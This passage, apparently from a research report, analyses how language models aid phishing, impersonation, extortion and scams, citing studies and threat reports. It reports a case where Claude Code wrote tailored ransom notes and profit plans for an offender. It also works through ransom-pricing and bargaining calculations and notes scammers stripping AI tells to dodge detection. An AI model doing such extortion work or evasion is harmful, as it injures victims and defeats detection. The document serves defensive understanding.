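The subject changed along with the sender, so it may explain some of the gap. A request about training is ordinary at work, while false job offers were the university's most common kind of phishing. A better test would send the same request from all three senders. Still, the result fits the survey in *Engineered Persuasion*, where participants were most likely to say they would open the link when a named sender mentioned their coworker.

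The emails used the supervisor's position but did not imitate a particular person. The text was a generic template that could have come from any supervisor. GPT-4 wrote it without samples of anyone's writing, which were apparently unnecessary.

The university's security team, not GPT-4, supplied the internal address and let the emails bypass the filters. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire about why. They gave an average of 4.77 out of 5 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their trust, and 3.43 to the one about urgency. Those 34 are a small, self-selected group, and nobody put the same questions to people who had ignored the emails. Still, their answers suggest that a real offender would gain more from a hijacked account than from better prose. In an earlier attack on the same university, offenders hijacked seven accounts, hid their activity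 with inbox rules and tried to divert payments overseas.

### Imitating how one person writes

Role-play may not fool a recipient who knows the supposed sender well. Ruth has read hundreds of her sister's messages and might notice an odd phrase. Researchers have tested whether models can imitate an individual's style, with either software or people who know the individual judging the imitations.

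In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could imitate the writing of about 400 ordinary people. They gave the models five samples of each person's writing and a summary of another text they had written, then asked for that text in the person's style. Software trained to tell whether two texts have the same author classified about 96 per cent of the imitated emails as the person's own writing, but only about 20 per cent of the imitated blog posts.

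The result for email is less alarming than it looks, because the software also accepted about 85 per cent of emails by models that had seen only the summary and no samples. It was probably responding largely to the subject matter. In a stricter test, other software had to pick the author from 150 people. Samples clearly helped, but the imitation was far from perfect. The person being imitated was among the software's top five guesses for 56 to 62 per cent of emails when the model had seen samples, and for 27 to 29 per cent when it had not.

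Newer models mostly failed a test with longer texts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models write product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers, using three samples at a time. For five of the models, the software attributed no more than 3 per cent of the reviews to the reviewer being imitated. Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5 per cent, largely by copying. It produced about 700 sentences that exactly matched the samples under each of two sets of instructions, one of which strongly warned against copying.

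Gupta and Ishihara distinguish copying from imitating a style, which makes sense for a linguist, but a fraudster has no reason to care about the difference. If the owner of Ruth's practice ends every email with the same joke, copying that joke would work very well in a fake email.

These tests are also limited as evidence about fraud because they used long texts. The reviews ran to hundreds of words, while a request to pay an invoice might take twenty. That is too few to reveal much of anyone's style, so a model that fails these tests could still write a convincing request.

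### How well friends can tell

People who know the person being impersonated can use shared memories as well as style to spot an impersonator. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model posing as that person. They accepted the real person as human 71 per cent of the time. The best commercial model, given a sample chat and notes on the person's past messages, was accepted as human 25 per cent of the time. A small open-weight model reached 44 per cent after the researchers retrained it on the person's messages and gave it similar notes.

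Retraining cost less than $5 in computing, and a version trained on 500 examples did about as well as the best commercial model. The participants knew they might be talking to a machine, so they were probably more suspicious than someone who receives an ordinary message. But the imitations were based on private messages, which most scammers would first have to steal.

Even friends and siblings had trouble spotting the imitation if they seldom texted the target, presumably because they didn't know how the target texted. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related difference when people ranked one volunteer's real replies against a small model's imitations. Seven acquaintances put the real replies first most often, but five strangers preferred some of the imitations. The study had only one target, but it suggests why a message in a distant executive's name might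 succeed where one in a sister's name would fail.

People can also struggle to tell a friend from another person imitating that friend. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) put groups of three friends into a text chat, where one had to work out which of the other two was the named friend and which was the imitator. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that chance could easily produce.

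The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author, using an older Gemini model and an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations. When the system competed with a friend who was also imitating him, his other friends picked the system as the real author in seven rounds out of ten. When it competed with the author, they picked the author in 13 rounds out of 20. Chance could easily explain both results, so the study does not show that the system was more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author. The rules also banned personal questions outside the set topic, which are the kind a suspicious friend would ask.

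The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores because they show what gave the system away. It overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and a catchphrase too early in the conversation. One friend called it incompetent and became suspicious when it did not argue back. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned a trip they had taken together.

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people reliably exposed the models by asking about current events or local conditions. A Ferrari executive also used a question to foil an impostor with a cloned voice in 2024, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. Some of these questions will become less useful as agents gain access to live news and search. An agent that could search a hijacked mailbox might also find details of the trip.

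An offender with access to the practice owner's mailbox would have years of messages to imitate, but he could also write from the owner's real address. The university emails suggest that a generic request from that address might be enough to get Ruth to pay. Imitating the owner would become more useful if she replied with a question.

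## Extortion: composing threats, setting the demand and bargaining

An offender who has broken into the mailbox of the dental practice where Ruth works can extort money without posing as anyone. The mailbox may hold patients' records, a complaint against a dentist, bank statements and the practice's insurance policy, and he can threaten to publish them unless the practice pays. He has to find what would hurt the practice most, decide how much to demand, and negotiate when the owner objects. A model may help much more with some of these tasks than with others. Finding the complaint mostly means reading thousands of emails, while the right amount to demand depends on facts about the practice, however well the threat is written.

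Most extortion of organisations involves *ransomware*, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. Many groups also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some now skip the encryption. According to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), theft alone is cheaper and less noticeable, and it still works on a victim with good backups. Stealing files makes their content more important, because an attacker who only encrypts them never needs to read them.

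### Finding what would hurt

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could find blackmail material in the public email archive of Enron, a collapsed American energy company. The archive holds about half a million messages sent or received by 150 employees. The researchers sorted the messages by employee, gave each set to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe everyone that employee was writing to. The model correctly concluded that one trader was having an affair. He exchanged messages about groceries and errands with a woman who appeared to be his wife, and flirted with a colleague he met in secret.

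This required combining hints from many messages, which a keyword search can't do. The model found one affair in 150 mailboxes, but nobody had a full list of the secrets in them, so we don't know how many it missed. The archive has also been public for two decades, so some of it may have been in the model's training data. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the affair reliably, and running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per mailbox.

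Conventional software found slightly more than 300 passwords in the archive for $1.50, and just under 70 per cent of the items it flagged were real passwords. A model found more than 600 for roughly $60 to $100, and over 95 per cent of the items it flagged were real. In another test, a model processed 680 recordings of Enron business calls for at most $15 and identified three that clearly incriminated the company. In a third test, an open-weight model described 540 photos from one researcher's phone, and Claude summarised the descriptions. The summary included medical information from a scanned invoice.

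These prices are from early 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to keep falling. The researchers did not test whether anyone would pay to keep such secrets private.

Criminals now seem to use models for this kind of reading. GuidePoint Security followed a negotiation in which FulcrumSec, a group that steals data without encrypting it, gave a victim step-by-step instructions for linking customers' identities across the victim's databases. The investigators infer that a model did the analysis, because the explanation was far beyond the group's usual ability and the negotiation was too short for a person to have worked out how the databases were connected. They did not see a model being used, and a former employee of the victim could also have written the explanation.

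FulcrumSec's own claims are consistent with this. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, reports that the group said it had used a team of AI agents to study files taken from the drug company Novo Nordisk, from which it first demanded $25 million. After an earlier theft, it claimed to have had ChatGPT summarize the victim's data and to have paid for this with an OpenAI access key stolen from the same victim. These claims are weaker evidence than an investigator's records would be, because they also serve to pressure victims.

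### Seventeen organisations and one offender

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of a model doing this work. An offender used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks and steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. He threatened to publish the data but encrypted nothing.

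Claude analysed the stolen financial data to suggest a ransom amount, then wrote a note for each victim that cited the victim's finances and number of employees. The notes also listed regulations that the victim might have broken by losing the data. They appeared when the victim's computers started up, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours with penalties that grew over time. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says some exceeded $500,000.

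Claude also drew up "profit plans" comparing ways to make money from each theft. The offender could extort the organisation, sell its data to other criminals, or target individuals named in the files. In a simulated example that Anthropic published, the plan for an organisation with donors included threatening the largest donors separately if the main demand failed.

Anthropic does not say whether any victim paid. If all 17 organisations received a demand, the offender could have earned anything from nothing to more than $8 million. It is also unclear whether he edited the notes, whether any victim tried to bargain, or what he would have demanded without the model. Anthropic describes the amounts as "optimal", but without payment records this can only mean that Claude calculated them from the victims' finances. The published notes are simulations, so they do not show how frightening the originals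 were. The case is strong evidence that one person can use a model to prepare tailored demands for many organisations, but it does not show how well the demands worked.

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes extortion, but Claude's known work in those cases was mostly technical. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. A Russian-speaking offender stole about 26 gigabytes from another victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either as a ransom or by selling the data. Anthropic does not describe Claude writing the demand in either case. It says people kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, including how to make money from what they stole.

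Uren describes two hackers who struggled to turn their access into cash. One used models to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and the other, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. In 2026, the security firm Sysdig found JADEPUFFER, a program that used a model to run a whole ransomware attack. It never saved the keys needed to decrypt the files, so even a victim who paid could not have recovered them. The payment address in its ransom note was a sample copied from Bitcoin's documentation.

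### What a bank statement is worth to an extortionist

An extortionist who asks for too much gets nothing, and one who asks for too little leaves money behind. A simple example shows how much he gains by knowing more about his victims. Suppose their reservation prices, the most each would pay, are spread evenly from 0 to 100. He makes one demand, p, and a victim pays if her reservation price is at least that high. On average he collects

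p × (100 − p)/100,

which is highest when p is 50. Half the victims pay 50 and the rest pay nothing, so he averages 25.

If stolen records show which fifth of the range each victim is in, he can set a different demand for each group.

| Victim's reservation price | Best demand | Share who pay | Average collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 10 | half | 5 |
| 20 to 40 | 20 | all | 20 |
| 40 to 60 | 40 | all | 40 |
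| 60 to 80 | 60 | all | 60 |
| 80 to 100 | 80 | all | 80 |

The five groups are equally large, so his average is (5 + 20 + 40 + 60 + 80)/5 = 41. In most groups he does best by asking for the lowest amount in the range. If he asked the middle group for 45 instead of 40, a quarter would refuse, and his average from that group would fall to 33.75.

His income rises by 64 per cent, and the share of victims who pay goes from 50 to 90 per cent. Slightly over half of the extra money comes from victims who would have refused to pay 50 but can afford the lower demand they now receive, so financial records help an extortionist with poor victims as well as rich ones. The richest victims pay more than before, while those with reservation prices between 50 and 60 pay less.

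The example assumes that the extortionist knows the distribution of reservation prices, places every victim in the right fifth and spends nothing on reading the records. It also assumes that victims believe the threat, expect payment to end it and don't bargain. Mistakes would reduce his gain, but even if he overestimated what 39 per cent of the victims in each fifth would pay, and got nothing from them, he would still average about 25.

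Comparing against a single demand for everyone probably exaggerates the value of stolen records, because extortionists already know something about their victims. GuidePoint Security notes that they commonly use business databases such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo to set ransoms. If public information shows which half of the range a victim is in, the extortionist averages about 31 without the stolen records, and the records add 10 rather than 16.

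A bank statement shows how much a victim could pay, which may be much more than the victim is willing to pay. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations, using records from the police and an incident response firm, and found that victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay. An extortionist who has read such a victim's accounts but doesn't know about the backups may demand far too much.

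Insurance records are especially useful to an extortionist because a policy can show how much money is available for a ransom. A ransom negotiator discussed on Schneier on Security used inside knowledge of victims' insurance limits and negotiating strategies to raise the payments attackers received. Meurs and colleagues found that insured victims got smaller discounts, as one would expect if attackers knew about the policies, but found no evidence that insured victims paid more often.

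An organisation should therefore protect its insurance policy, cash balances, loan agreements and any note of the ransom it would pay as carefully as it protects customer data, preferably by keeping them off the main network and out of ordinary email. After a break-in, managers should not discuss the most they would pay in mailboxes that the intruder may be reading. Storing these files in an obscure folder gives little protection, because a model may now find in minutes what once took a person days.

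### Bargaining while the losses grow

Most ransom demands are only an opening offer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, model what follows as a game of alternating offers. The attacker names a price in the first round, the victim accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the second, and so on. The victim loses money for as long as her files stay encrypted, so the key becomes less valuable to her with every round. After n rounds of length T, it is worth

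v(n) = ∫ ℓ(δ) dδ, taken from time nT onwards,

where ℓ(δ) is the rate at which she loses money at time δ. In other words, v(n) is the loss she can still avoid. She will never pay more than this, or more than she can afford, r_max. The attacker has a reservation price too, r_min, below which he walks away.

Suppose an outage will cost a firm $100,000, at $1,000 a round, and the attacker will take no less than $20,500. The two sides take turns making offers, starting with the attacker. After 79 rounds the firm can still avoid $21,000 of losses. One round later it can avoid only $20,000, which is less than the attacker will accept, so round 79 is the last in which they can agree, and he can ask for $21,000. In round 78 the firm has to offer that much, or he will wait. In round 77 he can ask for $22,000, because refusing would cost the firm another $1,000 before it settled for $21,000. The price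 rises by $1,000 for every two rounds further back, reaching $60,000 in round 1. Both sides can work this out, so he asks for $60,000 in the first round and the firm pays.

By the same reasoning, an attacker willing to take almost nothing would open at about $50,000, half the total loss. An attacker with a higher minimum can therefore charge more, as long as the victim believes the minimum is real and it is still low enough for a deal. This is why extortionists claim that a price is final.

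The calculation requires each side to know the other's limit. Zhang and colleagues say that the attacker can estimate the victim's losses from public accounts or stolen financial records. The victim can look at what the same group has accepted before. When neither knows the other's limit, bargaining takes longer and the outage costs more. The researchers propose a program that would take both limits encrypted and reveal only the resulting price, but the attacker would have to agree to use it.

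They also solve a version in which the loss is fixed and does not grow, which is closer to a threat of publication. The two sides then settle halfway between the attacker's minimum and the most the victim would pay:

r = (min{v, r_max} + r_min)/2.

If avoiding the loss is worth $100,000 to a firm that can raise only $30,000, and the attacker will accept no less than $10,000, they agree on $20,000, halfway between the two limits. If both sides know that an insurer will contribute another $80,000, the firm can afford the full $100,000 and the price rises to $55,000.

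Real negotiations are slower than the model predicts. Meurs and colleagues also examined 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 ransomware groups. None of the victims who exchanged ten messages or fewer got a discount or paid. Among those who exchanged more than 100 messages, 86 per cent got a discount, typically about two-thirds off, and 45 per cent paid. Victims who intend to pay have more reason to keep talking, so these figures don't show that exchanging more messages makes people pay.

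In the model, an extortionist also needs a reputation for keeping his word. If nobody will find out how he treats this victim, he gains nothing by handing over the key after she pays, so a rational victim would not pay. In practice, attackers usually handed over the key. Of the 119 victims who paid in the study by Meurs and colleagues, three received no key and at least nine faced further demands.

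A promise to delete stolen data is much harder to trust than a promise to supply a decryption key, because the victim can test the key but can't confirm that every copy of the data is gone. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that when police took over the LockBit group's systems in 2024, they found data that the group had promised paying victims it would delete. A model that writes a very reassuring promise still can't give the victim a way to check it.

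### Chatbots that negotiate

People who negotiate ransoms for attackers have to be paid and can handle only a limited number of victims. Meurs and colleagues argue that attackers therefore set a low, fixed price when they expect too little from a victim to justify bargaining. A program that negotiated cheaply would make it worthwhile to bargain with a dental practice as well as a hospital group. It wouldn't need to negotiate better than a person, although the best models can already compete with trained business students in haggling over a price.

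At least one criminal group has advertised such a program. In June 2025, an offender launched a ransomware brand called Global Group, whose victims discussed payment with an AI chatbot, according to Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025). Researchers at Picus Security concluded that the chatbot was meant to automate communication and put psychological pressure on victims, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* also reports. Global Group was defunct by the time ISACA published *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*. Criminal groups collapse for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about how well the chatbot worked.

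Other groups may have followed. Paul Caiazzo, chief threat officer at the security company Quorum Cyber, told an insurance conference that his team often dealt with an AI chatbot at the start of a negotiation, and that this had developed in the previous year. Urosevic, who reported the remark in *Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments*, describes the chatbots as handling only the opening stages. A person probably takes over when the negotiation turns to large sums, as in the scam compounds.

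Negotiators could also mistake older software for a language model. SC Media reports that groups such as Hive and Black Basta used chat pages with automated replies, scripted threats and countdown timers, so an instant, polished answer may come from a template. If a person types the messages and has a model improve them, no chatbot is involved.

DragonForce, a ransomware group, claims to employ lawyers, but GuidePoint Security suspects that it uses a language model instead. A model can produce plausible statements about a victim's legal duties whether or not they are right. DragonForce does offer its partners a similar "data analysis service", introduced in August 2025, which audits the stolen files and supplies call scripts, letters to managers and pseudo-legal advice, according to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight*. A company with its own lawyer can check legal claims like these within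 hours, but Ruth's employer might have to find a lawyer before the deadline passes.

### Sextortion in bulk

The sender of a bulk sextortion email claims to have used the recipient's webcam to film them watching pornography, and threatens to send the video to their contacts unless they pay in cryptocurrency. Usually there is no video, and the sender doesn't need to break into the recipient's computer. Senders email the same text to enormous numbers of people, sometimes adding an old password from a data breach to suggest that they did break in.

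The sender guesses at a secret that many people share instead of looking for one. He demands the same amount from everybody and rarely expects to bargain. His main difficulty is getting people to believe him, and a model that could only improve his grammar might not help much with that. True details about the recipient would help more, as the old password does.

Carlini and colleagues describe a more serious possibility, in which an offender has really copied the contents of thousands of computers and uses a model to look for a different secret on each one. Attackers have usually had to choose between a generic attack on many people and a tailored attack on a few, because tailoring takes human effort. In this scenario the offender would not need to bluff, and the threats could be as specific as those in the case of the 17 organisations.

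In other sextortion cases the offender does have intimate images, often because he posed as an admirer and persuaded the victim to send them. Daniel's threat to show Ruth's messages to her family is of this kind. He doesn't need a model to search her files, because she has told him over several weeks what she is ashamed of, and he can tell from her deposits roughly how much she can pay.

### Do model-written threats get paid more often?

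Neither Anthropic nor GuidePoint Security compares payments after model-written threats with payments after human-written ones. Meurs and colleagues have payment records but did not record whether attackers used AI. These sources therefore can't show whether a model's wording makes victims more likely to pay.

Overall payment rates don't show whether AI makes extortion more effective either. Among Coveware's clients who had only had data stolen, 15 per cent paid in the second quarter of 2026, a historically low rate. The rate had been 19 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*. Payments became rarer while criminals were adopting AI tools, but the rate might have fallen further if no attacker had used them. Coveware attributes the fall to victims' growing distrust of what happens after they pay.

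The figures also depend on which victims are sampled. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48 per cent of victims whose data had been encrypted said they paid. Those victims needed their files back and were answering a survey, whereas Coveware's figures come from clients who had hired professional help.

The average payment among Coveware's clients rose by 176 per cent in one quarter, to about $1.9 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. A few very large payments explain the difference, and a group called Silent Ransom, which stole confidential files from prominent law firms, was largely responsible. Its members phoned employees while posing as IT staff, and some walked into the offices. The firms paid because of what the files contained. Coveware does not mention AI in describing these thefts.

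Researchers could test the effect safely in a laboratory game. Participants would receive money, then a demand for part of it written by a person or a model, with a known penalty for refusing. Researchers could also compare a criminal group's negotiations before and after it introduced a chatbot, provided that its victims stayed similar. Bulk sextortion would be harder to study. If one recipient in 20,000 pays, an experiment with a few hundred people would probably record no payments, even if messages written by a model doubled that rate.

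## What automation costs and how much real fraud uses it

A bulk sextortion email can make money even if only one recipient in 20,000 pays, because it costs almost nothing to send and the sender rarely has to answer anyone. Romance-baiting takes weeks of replies, and most people who answer the first message will never pay. Each conversation uses up somebody's time, so whoever runs the scam has to decide which ones are worth continuing.

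### When a reply is worth answering

Suppose a victim pays $2,000 and following up one reply costs $20 in a worker's time. If p is the chance that this person will pay, following up makes money on average only when

p × $2,000 > $20,

so p has to be above 1 per cent. If a model does the same work for $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, or one person in 10,000. The model doesn't have to persuade anyone better than the worker did. It only has to make long shots affordable.

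Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many scam emails are absurd. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calls people "viable" if pursuing them would end in a profit. Being rich isn't enough, because the offender must also be able to get the money out. If each attempt costs C, each success brings a net gain of G, and a share d of the population is viable, then pursuing everyone pays when

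d > C/(G + C).

With a $2,000 payment and a $20 cost, G is $1,980 and the threshold is again 1 per cent.

### Why an absurd story can pay

Herley found that 51 per cent of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 per cent named some other West African country. By then many people associated the word "Nigeria" with scams. The scammers were already lying, so they could easily have claimed to be in a country that raised less suspicion, such as Switzerland.

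Herley argues that sending the email is free, but corresponding with the people who reply takes the scammer's time. A believable story would draw more replies and more eventual victims, but also many people who would see through it after the scammer had spent days on them. An outlandish story makes those people drop out before the scammer spends any time on them. Here is an invented example in which each victim pays $2,000.

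| | Absurd story | Believable story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 5 | 15 |
| Profit at $20 per reply | $8,000 | −$10,000 |
| Profit at $0.20 per reply | $9,980 | $29,600 |

The believable story becomes the better choice once a reply costs less than about $10.50. Recipients who spot scams by their silliness would then lose that clue.

Herley's explanation is a theory about incentives. He did not compare how much different emails earned, and some scammers may have mentioned Nigeria only because they were copying emails that had worked before.

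### Does cheap conversation remove the need to filter?

Scammers can also filter by choosing whom to approach. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100 is viable, and a success earns nine times what an attempt costs. The scammer ranks people by how promising they look, and he ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time. His most profitable plan is to pursue only 34 per cent of the viable people and 1.3 per cent of the others. Most viable people escape because he can't find them without wasting too much effort on the others.

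If the cost of an attempt falls to a hundredth of what it was and nothing else in the example changes, the same calculation shows that the scammer does best by pursuing about 98 per cent of the viable people and 62 per cent of the others. He still gains something by ranking people, but the ranking spares hardly any of his potential victims.

Low costs also help a scammer survive bad luck and bad guesses. Herley considers a scammer who spends $20 an attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. With a budget of $10,000, he has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. At $0.20 an attempt, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts and finds 50 victims on average. He can then study those victims to learn who is likely to pay, which he could not afford to do at $20 an attempt.

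In practice, scammers would probably filter targets at a later stage. In the scam compounds and at the fake dating agency, people took over as the payments grew. If closing a deal takes $100 of an experienced scammer's time and brings in $2,000, he needs at least a 5 per cent chance of success when he takes over to break even. The model's conversations with targets can be used to identify the likely payers, much as Weidinger and colleagues expected in 2021.

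Automation doesn't lower every cost of fraud. Herley points out that emptying bank accounts means recruiting and managing "mules", people who move the stolen money. A gang short of mules gains little from a thousand more conversations, and each one adds another person who might report the account.

Herley suggested fighting scammers by feeding them false victims. Hobbyists known as scam-baiters already did this by luring scammers into pointless correspondence. A human scammer can lose an afternoon this way, but a scammer who automates the replies loses very little.

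### The cost of a click

In their phishing experiment in Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an automated first email at just under three cents. They spent $20 on web searches and estimated about $100 for renting a graphics processor for 50 hours, a total of $120 for 4,010 emails. In their introduction, they instead give a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or about 4.5 cents each. The lower figure is better supported because the paper itemises it, but the difference hardly matters to an offender.

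The models' 3,310 emails drew 330 clicks, at a cost of 30 to 45 cents per click. The human expert spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or one for every 29 minutes of work. At the average American wage in early 2024, $34.55 an hour, each of those clicks costs $16.80, which is 37 to 56 times the models' cost. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, each costs $1.09, or about two to four times the models' cost.

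For someone who would otherwise send a generic email, the benefit of tailoring is only the extra clicks. People with public information available about them clicked 5.9 per cent of the time when sent a generic email, so about 186 of the 330 clicks would probably have happened without tailoring. The other 144 cost between $0.69 and $1.04 each.

These figures leave out a lot of work. The researchers built the software, retrained a model on invented examples, and read every email before it went out, removing four. At ten seconds an email, that reading would take more than nine hours, though an offender could skip it. An offender also has to pay for web addresses and replace them when spam filters block them.

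### From clicks to profit

Heiding and colleagues estimated what the clicks are worth. They assumed that a successful phishing attack brings in $136, an industry figure. They found no credible estimate of the share of clicks that lead to a payment, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate shopping and business websites become customers. The median rate was 2.35 per cent, and rates ranged from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent across industries. On those assumptions, a click is worth $3.20 at the median rate, with a range from $0.82 to $10.74.

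They then calculated profit per hour, subtracting what the offender could have earned in an ordinary job. Their automated emails cost five cents each, took one minute of human time and drew clicks from 53.8 per cent of recipients. For an offender who could earn the average American wage, that gives

60 × (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.05) − $34.55 ≈ $66 an hour.

A human expert who takes 30 minutes per email would earn $31.10 an hour less than in an ordinary job. At the global average wage, the expert would earn $1.20 more and the automated system $98 more. Having a person check the automated emails reduces profit, because checking takes time and barely increases clicks.

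The click rate of 53.8 per cent comes from a small group of volunteers. Substituting Braunschweig's 10.4 per cent in the same formula gives the automated system a loss of $17.60 an hour at the American wage and a profit of $14.70 an hour at the global one. At the American wage, the system still does better than a human expert, provided the expert does no better than in the original calculation.

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate profits because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. An hour of automated sending produces about 32 clicks. If each one needed five minutes of human attention, the offender would have almost three more hours of work, and his earnings before subtracting a wage would fall from $100 an hour to $27. Fraud would therefore be more profitable if a machine could also do the work that follows a click.

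Building the system also costs an estimated $16,120, based on 260 hours of work at $62 an hour. At the global average wage, an offender recovers this after emailing 2,832 people if a high share of clicks lead to payment, 9,878 at the median share and 45,860 at the lowest. With the Braunschweig click rate, the median figure rises to about 66,000. Someone who buys or copies a finished tool could start making money much sooner.

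According to the paper's summary, automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. That figure is hard to interpret. At the global average wage, the hourly profits give a ratio of about 82 with the median conversion rate and 36 with the highest. The ratios are unstable because the human expert barely breaks even, making $1.20 an hour with a standard error of $1.10. A small change in the assumptions could make the ratio enormous or meaningless. A more robust finding is that automation lets one person send many more tailored emails per hour of work.

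### When the workers are captives

Gressel and colleagues describe trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations at once. Their bosses may pay them very little but do pay for food, beds and guards, so an ordinary wage is the wrong figure to compare with the cost of automation.

On the Braunschweig figures, a human writer as good as the expert would have to cost less than about 60 to 95 cents an hour to match the models' price per click. Few free workers would accept that wage. Trafficked workers can be forced to, but one writing in a foreign language is unlikely to have the expert's skill.

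In long conversations the gap may be even narrower. Suppose a compound spends $15 a day on a worker who keeps 30 conversations going, or 50 cents per conversation per day. To be cheaper, a model would have to process the messages and history and reply all day for less than 50 cents, including the cost of anyone who checks its work. It may well do so, but the saving would be far smaller than the hundredfold drop from $20 to $0.20.

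A model can also make captive workers more valuable to a scam compound instead of replacing them. A worker who speaks only Chinese can court an American if a model translates both sides of the conversation. The compound can then recruit whoever is available, even if they speak no English.

This seems to fit the Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July 2026, which was probably based in or near Poipet, a city with many reported scam compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to translate messages and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share purchases. But the network still wanted people to type messages, and it used ChatGPT to advertise "chatter" jobs in Poipet that came with flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. Its records of salary deductions and loan repayments suggest that the bosses recovered some of their labour costs from the workers.

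### What the FBI counted

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2 per cent) contained information related to AI, with losses of $893.3 million (4.3 per cent of the total). The table compares some of the crimes most relevant to language models, using IC3's separate count of references to AI.

| Crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints about that crime | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
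|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |

The count partly measures how easy AI is to notice, so it does not show that fraudsters use AI fifteen times as often in investment fraud as in phishing. Investment scams often feature fake videos of celebrities or company heads, which a victim may later recognise as artificial, while a phishing email written by a model looks like any other email.

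The $893 million figure could also be too high, because a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" might mention AI in the complaint even if a person had written every message. Investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent of the AI-related losses, so such complaints could raise the total considerably. The true losses from fraud that used AI may therefore be higher or lower than $893 million, a figure that covers cloned voices and fake videos as well as text.

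IC3 argues that because total investment losses were above $8 billion, many victims must not realise how far AI was involved. Many victims probably don't, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion doesn't show this, because it would look the same if most investment scammers had not used AI.

Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because many of the complaints that mention AI concern investment fraud, where losses are large anyway. Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $117,000 for the rest. In romance fraud, the average is lower for complaints that mention AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 for all romance complaints. Neither comparison shows that AI changed how much victims lost, because people who lose more may investigate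 more carefully how it happened and so be more likely to mention AI.

People aged 60 and over filed 20 per cent of all complaints but only 14 per cent of those that mentioned AI. Scammers may use AI less often on older people, or older victims may be less likely to recognise it. IC3 did not record AI as a category in earlier years, so there is no trend data yet.

### How much malicious email do models write?

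Researchers could avoid relying on victims by collecting malicious emails and estimating how many were written by a model, but they would need a reliable detector. In 2024, Bethany and colleagues described recognising model-written text without knowing which model produced it as a "largely unsolved" problem. They ran a small test with 5,000 human emails and imitations by a single open-weight model. A detector trained on one model's text may learn patterns specific to that model and miss text from others.

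Even a good detector can give a misleading estimate of how many malicious emails language models wrote. Heiding and colleagues cite a method that reached 96 per cent accuracy by analysing writing style. Suppose a detector is right 96 per cent of the time about both model-written and human-written emails, and models wrote 50 out of 1,000 malicious emails. It would flag 48 of those 50, but also 38 of the 950 that people wrote. The estimated share of model-written emails would be 8.6 per cent, although the true share is 5 per cent. Analysts can correct for this if they know the error rates, but they know them only for their test emails, and criminals may write differently or use other models.

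Criminals may also hide signs that a model wrote their messages. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that scammers probably based in Cambodia had told ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its output, since many readers take them as a sign of AI. It is also unclear what should count as model-written fraud. If a worker composes a message in Chinese and a model translates it, a detector may classify the English text as the model's work even though a person invented the story. And if a gang sends one model-written template to a million people, the measured share of fraud written by models depends heavily on whether emails or distinct texts are counted.

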